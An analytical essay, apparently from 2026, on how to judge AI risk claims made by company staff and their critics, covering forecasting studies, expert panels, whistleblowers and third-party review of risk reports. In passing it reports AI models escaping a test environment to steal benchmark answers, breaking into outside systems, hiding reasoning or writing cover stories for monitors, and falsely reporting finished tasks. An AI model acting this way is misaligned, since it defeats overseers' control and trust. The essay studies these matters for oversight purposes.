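| | Chance that evaluators find these abilities | Risk of catastrophe now | Risk if they do | Risk if they don't |
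|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (worried) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The gap between Blake and Yael grows from about 23 percentage points to 30 if the evaluators find these abilities, and shrinks to 19 if they don't. Averaged over both possibilities, it narrows by only about one point. So the best crux in the study would reduce the disagreement mostly by reassuring the worried side if the evaluators didn't find the abilities.

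The groups mostly wanted different evidence. Sceptics would learn most from whether superforecasters became more worried, and the worried group from whether leading alignment researchers became less worried. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median worried participant would lower their own from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating their peers' opinions as a sign that new evidence had appeared, which is sensible. But it also means neither group would be much impressed if the other's experts changed their minds.

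Some striking events turned out not to be cruxes. One was AI solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, which the sceptics gave a 20% chance and the worried group 10%. On any ordinary reading this has now happened. But the median sceptic had expected it to leave the risk at about 0.1%, and the median worried participant had expected a risk of 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't. Neither side had thought results like this year's would settle much, though some people cite them as proof that the worried side was right.

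The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very unhappy within the next thousand years. The sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the worried group expected it in 2045. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon things will go wrong, and a forecasting test could take centuries to settle that.

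These tests depend on people knowing how they would react to events, and there are signs that they don't. When the worried group spent ten minutes on a question about two AI disasters with growing death tolls, the median participant said such disasters would raise the risk to 37%. After about an hour's work on a similar question, the median answer was 17%, below their starting estimate. The worried group also expected new policies to make little difference to their views, but several later became less worried because of political attention to AI. An observer should hold both sides to what they wrote down, but shouldn't be too surprised if sincere people don't change their views as they predicted.

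### Conditional trees

The participants considered each event separately and never said what they would think if several happened together. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that can fill this gap. Experts choose questions that would be especially informative and draw them as a simplified Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each event depends on others.

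For example, an expert might put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and name the discovery of self-copying models as the most informative event of the next few years. She gives the discovery a 25% chance, and puts the risk at 35% if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. These figures are consistent, because 0.25 × 35 + 0.75 × 15 = 20. She then adds a second question, whether governments would respond to such a discovery by halting the training of larger models. She gives that a 40% chance, and puts the risk at 20% if they do and 45% if they don't, which gives a weighted average of 35%.

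If a company researcher drew the same tree, the two could find the branch on which they disagree. They might agree that self-copying models are likely and that such models would be dangerous without a halt, but disagree about whether governments would act. Neither would then have much reason to accuse the other of misreading the evidence about models. The drawback is that a tree with only five levels of yes-or-no questions has 32 endings, and nobody has much practice in forecasting what would happen after four improbable events.

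### A standing panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closer to comparing insiders with outsiders. Since June 2025 it has regularly surveyed more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy.

In the first three rounds, the institute found no systematic difference between the expert groups. It compared them in pairs on every question where one answer clearly meant faster progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20. Because the comparisons overlap a great deal, the small excess is weak evidence of a real difference. On questions about progress, people in the industry seem to answer much as economists and professors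 do.

This is good evidence against the idea that everyone who earns a living from AI exaggerates its progress. It is weaker evidence about frontier companies, because only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 gave forecasts 10 points higher than their industry colleagues, the industry average would rise by less than 3 points, which would be easy to miss. The questions were mostly about capability and its effects on society, so the answers don't show whether company staff underestimate how badly their models behave.

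Company leaders expect much faster change than the panel does. In January 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. In spring 2026 the panel's experts were asked when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence existed, and their median answer was 2050, assuming it happened this century. Amodei has also said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, while the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030. The definitions differ, but not by enough to explain gaps this large. Since the industry experts on the panel agree with the rest of it, an observer shouldn't treat a chief executive's forecast as the opinion of people who work in the industry.

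The panel has been too cautious so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that, at the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a very hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This is weaker evidence of a four-year error than it seems, because the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a reader pointed out that earlier models had already solved three between them.

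A second miss is harder to excuse. In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

The expert and superforecaster panellists have raised their forecasts of AI's impact. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people in 2025 and again in spring 2026 to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. The public's ratings hardly changed.

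In 2025 the median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter gave 30% or less, and another quarter gave at least 81%. As Todd reported, AI seems to have solved one of these problems in September 2026.

A forecast of 60% for something that happens gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but the score doesn't show how surprised the panel should be. An expert who had spread the 60% evenly over the fifteen years would have given only about 6% to a solution by the end of 2026. A likelihood ratio of 5 would favour a rival who had given 30% to that earlier date, but the question as worded scores only the probability of a solution by 2040. Organisers who want to know who misjudges the speed of progress should ask for probabilities at several dates.

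### What exactly did the question ask?

The panel's results also led to a dispute about wording. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and at first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious, so anyone who expected less had no option to choose. That scenario included AI that could do about half of freelance programming jobs that take around eight hours, and household robots that could make coffee. The institute replied that it had asked which scenario would best match reality, so "slow" also covered slower outcomes, but agreed that its summaries should have said so.

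The critic's other, more serious objection was that the institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, rather than how probable each scenario was. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 51% chance of an AI revolution so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 49% chance that nobody will. Her best answer is 51% if the organisers penalise the squared error, but 100% if they penalise the plain distance from the result. Another panellist who was certain that 51% would choose "rapid" would answer 51% under either rule. The institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

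The format of an answer can matter even more than the wording. When the institute asked members of the public how likely human extinction was by 2100, the median answer was 5% when they had to give a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they had to give odds and saw examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning. Participants discussing *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about how much this would affect experts, who are more used to such numbers. Until this is known, an organiser should at least give company staff and their critics identical forms.

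### Questions nobody can wait for

Some organisers try to score forecasts about extinction without waiting for the outcome. Reciprocal scoring does this by rewarding forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if several teams each expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for all of them to choose.

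Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this on questions that did have answers. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and rewarded others for accuracy. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends using such measures alongside ordinary accuracy scores for topics where the outcome comes too late to be useful.

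The method rewards people for guessing the consensus, whether or not it is right. Suppose ten people forecast the chance of a catastrophe, and eight of them think it is 2%. The other two have seen alarming test results inside a company and think it is 20%. If the target is the group's median, the two will score best by writing 2%, and nobody will learn what they know. In a mixed group, the target also depends on which side recruited more forecasters. With sixty company staff and forty critics, the median will probably be close to what staff think.

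In the 2022 tournament, the participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates were right. Those participants may have had better judgement in general, or they may have held common opinions, which could make it easier to guess what others think.

Reciprocal scoring is more useful for checking whether the two sides understand each other. Company staff and critics could each predict the other group's median answer to every question. A critic who expects the staff's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe to be 0.1%, when it is 10%, has been arguing against a view that the typical staff member doesn't hold.

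### A test for the next model releases

Nobody has yet run a test of this kind on how often new models misbehave, which is where Gao thinks his colleagues go wrong. An organiser could draw forty research staff at random from each of four companies, and recruit eighty alarmed critics and eighty sceptics with similar technical experience. She would keep the two groups of outsiders separate, because their errors may run in opposite directions. All of them would forecast the next three major releases from each company. For every release they would give the probability that the model does each of the following:

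- falsely reports that it has finished at least 5% of a set of difficult tasks;
- tampers with the checks on its work in at least 2% of tasks that it can't complete honestly;
- tries to leave its test environment at least once in a thousand runs;
- denies a mistake, when a user asks about it directly, in at least 10% of cases.

An independent evaluator would write the tasks, keep them secret and run them on every model. The evaluator should test the version that a company plans to release even if the company then cancels the release. Otherwise the worst models would be missing from the results, and whoever had predicted trouble would get no credit for being right.

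Staff may know things about their employer's next model that outsiders don't, so participants should forecast twice, once before any of them has used the model and again after everyone has had the same week of access. If the outsiders' errors shrink once they have access, their earlier errors probably came from missing information. Staff should also make forecasts for other companies' models. If they expect too few failures from their own employer's models but not from its rivals', loyalty is a better explanation than general optimism about AI.

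Misbehaviour counts as a "yes" on every question, so a negative average signed error means a group expected too little of it. The difference between two groups' average errors equals the difference between their average forecasts, which the organiser will know before anyone tests a model. She needs the outcomes to find out which group's average error is closer to zero.

Twelve releases and four kinds of failure make 48 questions. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.1, the 48 questions provide only about as much evidence as eight independent ones. If one group forecasts 70% and the other 50%, the expected result is odds of only about 2 to 1 in favour of the group that was right. With forecasts of 90% and 50%, the odds would be about 22 to 1. The organiser should therefore run a pilot with other people first, and adjust the thresholds until staff and critics disagree sharply about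 most of the questions.

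## What insiders know and what their testimony is worth

Until someone runs such a test, outsiders will learn about unreleased models mainly from what company staff choose to tell them. Staff have seen evidence that their critics haven't, but they also work under the pressures that Gao describes. An observer who trusts staff over their critics is assuming that the evidence improves their judgement more than the pressures distort it.

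### Two and a half months

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris, the researcher at Redwood Research who recommends working with companies, tries to estimate how useful inside information is. He compares joining a frontier company and seeing what its employees see with learning now everything he would otherwise know about AI *n* months from now. He asks how large *n* must be for the two to be equally useful for making AI go well. His median guess in 2026 was 2.5 months, and the company staff he asked gave a similar median answer.

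The number is specific to Shlegeris, who knows many company researchers and hears a lot of gossip. It would be larger for a critic who relies on published papers. The number also excludes the benefit of doing research with the newest models.

He thinks the most valuable inside knowledge is about safety work: which alignment problems come up in training, how the company handles them, and how people there react to signs that a model is misaligned. He ranks knowledge of what new models can do second. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months. Competition has since shortened such delays. Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model one month after it began using the model internally. He ranks secrets about algorithms and model design last because few of them have much to do with safety.

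Insiders also know less than outsiders may imagine. They see mainly their own company's secrets, and companies keep some things from their own staff, though Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between a researcher like him and the chief executive. Many insiders are also new. One OpenAI employee has written that the company roughly doubled in size every year they worked there. If so, at least half of its staff at the end of each year had been there for less than a year. Ellsberg thought people need two or three years to stop overrating secrets.

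Shlegeris expects the gap to shrink for a while and then grow, perhaps a great deal, once AI does much of the companies' research. A company whose models were speeding up its own work might get far enough ahead to keep its best model to itself, and more progress would then happen during each month of delay. The gap may already be growing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people there are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

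When the question is how fast AI is progressing, it is easy to calculate the error caused by out-of-date information. Suppose the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months. An outsider whose knowledge is 2.5 months out of date will put the current length at about 65% of the correct figure. An insider will be more accurate unless pressure lowers her estimate by more than a third. If the company has kept a model secret for ten months, the outsider's estimate will be only 18% of the correct figure, and even a badly biased insider could be more accurate.

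The same information helps much less with estimating the risk of catastrophe. Moving a critic from 20% down to an insider's 2% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 12. Shlegeris knows some company employees whose views on misalignment changed moderately because of what they learned inside, and others who say it made little difference. Neither group seems to have seen evidence that strong.

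Insiders' testimony about alignment is of mixed value, because the knowledge Shlegeris values most concerns the matters where the pressures Gao describes act most directly. An observer should probably believe an employee's account of what happened in training over a critic's guess, but she has less reason to accept the employee's opinion that the problem is under control.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

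The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, when she can't follow the subject herself. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), he lists five kinds of evidence she could use:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other;
- how many other experts agree with each;
- what people who can judge expertise think of each, including their formal qualifications;
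- each expert's interests and biases;
- each expert's track record.

Secrecy makes arguments less useful here than usual. A novice who can't assess a technical claim may still notice that one expert keeps answering objections while the other avoids them. But an insider whose best evidence is confidential will look just like one who has none. Qualifications don't distinguish the groups either, since both include eminent scientists and most people competent to rank them have already taken a side.

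Goldman warns against simply counting how many people agree. If a guru's followers would agree with him whether or not he was right, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence that he is right, however many of them there are. The same is nearly true of critics who all took their view from the same essays, and of employees who took theirs from the same managers. Agreement between staff at rival companies is stronger evidence, as long as they reached their views separately.

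He thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A layperson who can't check an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse can still see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day. Similarly, once a model is public, outsiders can use it to check what staff said about it before release. An observer could record what employees said about each model in advance and see whose descriptions proved accurate. This works for claims about capability, to some extent for claims about alignment, and hardly at all for claims about catastrophe.

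An observer can use a person's interests and biases to judge how much weight to give each of their statements, because a statement that goes against them is stronger evidence than one that fits them. When both sides have interests and biases, though, these don't show which side is right.

### Reassurance and alarm

Suppose an employee calls a model safe 95% of the time when it is safe, and 80% of the time when it isn't. An observer starts with a 50% belief that the model is safe. If the employee says it is, her belief rises to

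0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%

which is hardly worth the conversation. But the employee raises an alarm only 5% of the time when the model is safe and 20% of the time when it isn't. An alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4, and takes her belief that the model is dangerous to 80%. For a committed critic with the opposite slant, the figures are reversed:

| Speaker | Says "safe" if it is safe | Says "safe" if it isn't | Observer's belief in safety after "safe" | After "dangerous" |
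|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Critic | 20% | 5% | 80% | 46% |

An observer who ignored both people for being biased would miss the two most informative things they could say. It would take about eight independent reassurances from employees like this one to cancel one alarm.

However, the ratio of 4 applies to an employee whom the observer chose at random and asked, not to one who comes forward. In a company of 1,000 people who judge independently, about 50 would be alarmed by a safe model and about 200 by a dangerous one, so a reporter could find 25 alarmed employees in either case.

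The result also depends on how often people raise false alarms. If raising an alarm brings fame, an employee might do it 15% of the time when the model is safe and 25% of the time when it isn't. An alarm would then raise an observer's estimate that the model is unsafe only from 50% to 62.5%.

### Whether a warning costs anything

The employee's alarm is a statement against interest, testimony that harms the speaker's own interests and so is harder to attribute to bias. By the same logic, American courts may admit a second-hand report of what an absent witness said if it was so damaging to that witness's interests that a reasonable person would have said it only if they believed it. The argument fails if the speaker had little to lose, or stood to gain more than they lost.

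Last July, OpenAI announced that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face had caught the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing, and had already gone to law enforcement. OpenAI might not have been able to hide its part for long, so even a secretive company would have had good reason to make such a damaging admission. The facts OpenAI disclosed matter a lot for judging the models, but the disclosure is weaker evidence of how candid the company would be if nobody else knew.

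Warnings from company leaders are harder to classify, because they may be the "doom marketing" that critics complain about. But if an executive says a model is so powerful that the company struggles to control it, a sceptic can discount the claim about power and still take the claim about control seriously, since few customers want a product that its maker can't control.

A warning may also bring regulation that helps the company giving it. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, described how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raised the possibility that the companies want to block new competitors.

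The charge is easier to assess if we ask which companies each part of the plan would burden. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one. A $20 million bill for audits would be trivial for Anthropic but could ruin a start-up, so that part fits Sacks's explanation. The wait fits it badly because it would mostly hold back the companies with the strongest models and give everyone else time to catch up.

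Sacks had proposed a more demanding test in September. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. A company that did this would certainly be acting against its commercial interest. None has done so, but this proves little about their sincerity, because a company that was worried might still carry on if it expected a less careful rival to overtake it.

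Smaller sacrifices are easier to interpret. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman saying that the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. How much these delays show about the companies' priorities depends on how long they lasted and whether a rival gained from them.

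Whether a statement goes against the speaker's interest can also change within a day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours on September 12. Since then, an employee of one of these companies who warns about AI in general has been agreeing with their employer. Statements that still go against the employer are more specific, for instance that a certain model should not be released or that a manager skipped a test.

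### Why silence proves little

Most company staff have never spoken publicly about the danger. For years, their silence could have come from contracts as easily as from confidence. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth.

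After journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI released former staff from them. It said it had never cancelled anyone's earned shares and never would. US senators then asked whether it would also give up its power to bar former staff from private share sales, the main way to turn the shares into money. OpenAI repeated its promise not to cancel shares but didn't answer the question.

Suppose 30% of worried leavers would speak publicly if they were free to, but only 3% would if they had signed an agreement restricting what they can say, and that leavers who aren't worried never speak. An observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a certain leaver is worried. If the leaver says nothing, that estimate should fall to 41% if she was free to speak, but only to 49% if she had signed the agreement. The early silence of former OpenAI staff therefore gave almost no reassurance, and neither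 does the silence of Anthropic staff who signed the secret agreements that Carlsmith mentions.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism, to let staff report concerns anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, which suggests they expected retaliation.

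Contracts are only one cause of silence, because some employees may have no opinion to share. The OpenAI employee who described the company's growth also wrote that for most people a job is just a job, and that they don't have strong beliefs about where their work is leading. The same employee wrote that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join, and that many who do join leave because they feel stressed or sidelined.

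### Eleven hundred signatures

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) copied a list of signatories on the day of publication. It has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison gives a later total of 1,324.

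Tyler Johnston, who founded a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that such agreement between bitter rivals is a warning people should heed. The warning would be stronger if the signatories had reached their views separately, but Altman said that OpenAI helped shape the wording, and two non-profits helped organise the letter. By the formula given earlier for correlated errors, 1,134 opinions with a correlation of 0.2 between each pair carry about as much information as five independent ones.

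Signing was also fairly safe for many of them. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, and Amodei signed it.

An earlier letter suggests how much an employer's approval matters. In February, staff at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to adopt limits on military AI like those Anthropic was defending. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported just over 160 signatures from Google and just over 40 from OpenAI. The July letter had about eight times as many signatures from OpenAI staff, but less than a fifth more from staff at Google, which wasn't among the endorsers Stan names. The letters were about different subjects, and OpenAI staff may have cared more about the second. Still, we would expect this pattern if many people sign when their employer agrees with them.

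Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories (24%) withheld their names. They may have feared something other than their managers, such as online abuse or trouble with a future employer.

The signatories also hold a wide range of opinions. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a Google researcher who signed although he thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He would rather have a plan than react in panic during a crisis. Gao signed too, and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% could want the option to slow down as much as someone who puts it at 50%. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders think that option is worth having, but poor evidence of how dangerous they think AI is.

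### People who leave and people who stay

Jacob Coxon's name is on the July list, along with those of hundreds of colleagues who kept their jobs. Resigning from Anthropic in September cost him much more. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he gave up his shares, and Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that he left two months before his stock options would have vested. Coxon said that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

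The sacrifice is strong evidence that Coxon believed what he said, which makes deliberate spin unlikely. It is much weaker evidence that he was right, because a person can give up a fortune for a belief he picked up from frightened friends. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw Coxon's posts, so he may also have gained something.

*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". The timing gives his suspicion some support, because the companies endorsed a slower pace within days. But the same sequence would also occur if a sincere resignation had put pressure on executives, or if the summer's incidents had alarmed everybody at once. Private compensation for the lost shares would be real evidence of orchestration.

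When someone who left and someone who stayed agree on a fact, selection is a poor explanation, because it tends to push the two groups' views apart. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. An observer can give that admission a fair amount of weight, but should give less to the two men's shared estimate of the danger, since they had worked in the same place and could have influenced each other.

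They still drew opposite conclusions about whether to stay. That choice depends on how much good a person thinks they can do inside, so neither resigning nor staying reliably shows how dangerous they think the models are.

### Two dozen unnamed sources

Mills based the November article on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees also said executives no longer understood how serious the risks are.

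These complaints go against the employers, whereas signing the July letter did not. But unnamed people risk less than Coxon did, and readers can't check who they are or what grudges they hold. Readers also can't tell from the number of sources what share of staff "many" refers to. Two dozen alarmed people could be 20% of a group of 120 or 1% of a group of 2,400, and a reporter looking for worried staff will hear less from calm ones.

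The companies' replies are mildly informative. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the hardest safety work is still ahead. Neither company denied in the quoted replies that staff have these doubts, and a company would normally want to deny a false story that its best products are unfit for sale. But both companies were already arguing for a slower pace, so they were less likely to deny the story even if it was exaggerated.

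The sources' most useful claim, because someone could check it, was that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If this is true, the companies have transcripts that show it.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, forbids companies from punishing employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It protects reports to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. An engineer in another department who happened to learn of a danger would have to rely on more general laws, most of which are about illegal conduct. SB 53 gives no special protection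 to someone who posts a warning online or talks to a reporter, as the people in most of the cases above did.

Stronger protection for staff who speak out would make each warning weaker evidence, because speaking would be less risky, but it would make the testimony as a whole more informative. Suppose that 2% of worried staff and 0.1% of other staff speak out today, and that with good protection the figures would be 40% and 5%. The likelihood ratio of a warning, as evidence that the speaker is worried, would fall from 20 to 8. But warnings would be far more common, and silence would be stronger evidence that an employee isn't worried. If an observer thought an employee was 50% likely to be worried and then heard nothing, her estimate would stay at about 50% today but drop to 39% with protection.

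### Asking staff anonymously

A survey could replace much of this guesswork, because it would show what share of the employees asked are alarmed. Shlegeris says he would like a proper survey about the value of inside information. A single organisation could ask a random sample of staff at each company whether they would release the strongest internal model, whether they have ever kept a safety concern to themselves, and how likely they think catastrophe is.

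Staff might not trust a promise of anonymity, especially on a small team. Survey researchers can get round this with a method called randomised response. Each person privately tosses a coin before answering a sensitive question, such as "Have you held back a safety concern?" On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they say yes regardless. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but the organisers can still estimate the total. If 60% say yes, about 50 points of that come from tails. The other 10 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of staff have held something back. This method is less precise than a direct question that everyone answered honestly. With 400 respondents, the standard error is about 5 points instead of 2.

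Comparing private answers with public statements would show how much pressure from the companies affects what people say, separately from what they believe. The organisers should ask critics matching questions, since critics may also have doubts they don't share with their donors or readers. They should also ask employees how closely they have worked with the unreleased models. If the people who know those models best are more worried than their colleagues, inside information probably causes alarm. If they are calmer, that information may be reassuring, or they may have grown attached to what they built.

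The survey would need a high response rate, because worried people may be keener to answer and the companies could discourage everyone else. Even a perfect survey would only establish what staff believe. If 40% thought a model was unsafe, they might all be relying on the same internal test, which could be wrong.

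## Checking an organisation's judgements by inspection and experiment

If all staff rely on an internal test that might be wrong, someone has to examine the test. An inspector with access can compare what a company's researchers concluded with what their evidence supports, which isn't possible from employee testimony. Experimenters can make a similar comparison from outside by asking people to estimate something and then measuring it.

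### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July. It rated the risk from misalignment as low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this was a worse safety verdict than the company had given itself in February.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims. One is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without getting caught. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. A third is that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned only in certain situations.

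In October, three METR researchers assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less credit to the alignment training and the safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

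The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the company left out of the public one. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their reaction is a counterexample to the reply, always available to company staff, that a critic would worry less if she saw what they see.

Jurkovic and colleagues, however, based the review solely on the internal report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the conclusion followed from the evidence in the report, but they would have had little chance of noticing if Anthropic's researchers had overlooked an awkward result or chosen unrepresentative examples.

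### Agreeing with a conclusion for different reasons

The reviewers' reasons matter because they affect what to expect from the next model. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable of causing one, is misaligned and gets past the safeguards. A company and a reviewer might fill in the probabilities like this, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold:

| | Capable | Misaligned | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk once a model is certainly capable |
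|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 20% | 2% | 10% | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| Reviewer | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% | 10% |

The company and the reviewer would both call the current model's risk low, so a survey about that model would find almost no disagreement. But for a sufficiently capable model, the reviewer's estimate of the risk is fifty times the company's. If the current model does no harm, that won't show whose reasoning was better, because both expected it.

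In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but faulted the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. It also noticed that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no".

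METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public accounts of the model automating a key field.

One miscounted answer is no evidence of bias, because anybody can make a mistake. But an inspector could record such mistakes over several years and check how many favoured the company. If nine of ten mistakes did, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because random mistakes would favour the company that often only about 1% of the time. The inspector could check a critic's publications in the same way.

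Preparing for an inspection can also expose mistakes. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic says it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had relied on an AI agent for the search, so haste seems a more likely cause of the miss than bias.

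### Companies testing each other's models

A rival company has the expertise to inspect a model and no wish to make it look good. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published safety tests of each other's publicly released models. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* that OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested models including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

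Anthropic found some worrying behaviour in those two models, especially a willingness to help with misuse. But according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, it also concluded that two other OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, were aligned as well as its own or better. The praise is more credible than the criticism because Anthropic had no commercial reason to recommend a competitor's product. It may have had a diplomatic reason to do so, since OpenAI was writing about Anthropic's models at the same time.

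An exchange like this could also measure favouritism if both companies ran the same tests on every model. Suppose company A finds misbehaviour in 4% of tests of its own model and 8% of tests of B's, while B finds it in 5% of tests of its own model and 7% of tests of A's. A's model is then 4 points better than B's in A's results and 2 points worse in B's. Whatever the real difference between the models, the two companies' favouritism adds up to 6 points. These figures don't show each company's share, but a neutral tester could find it by running the same tests.

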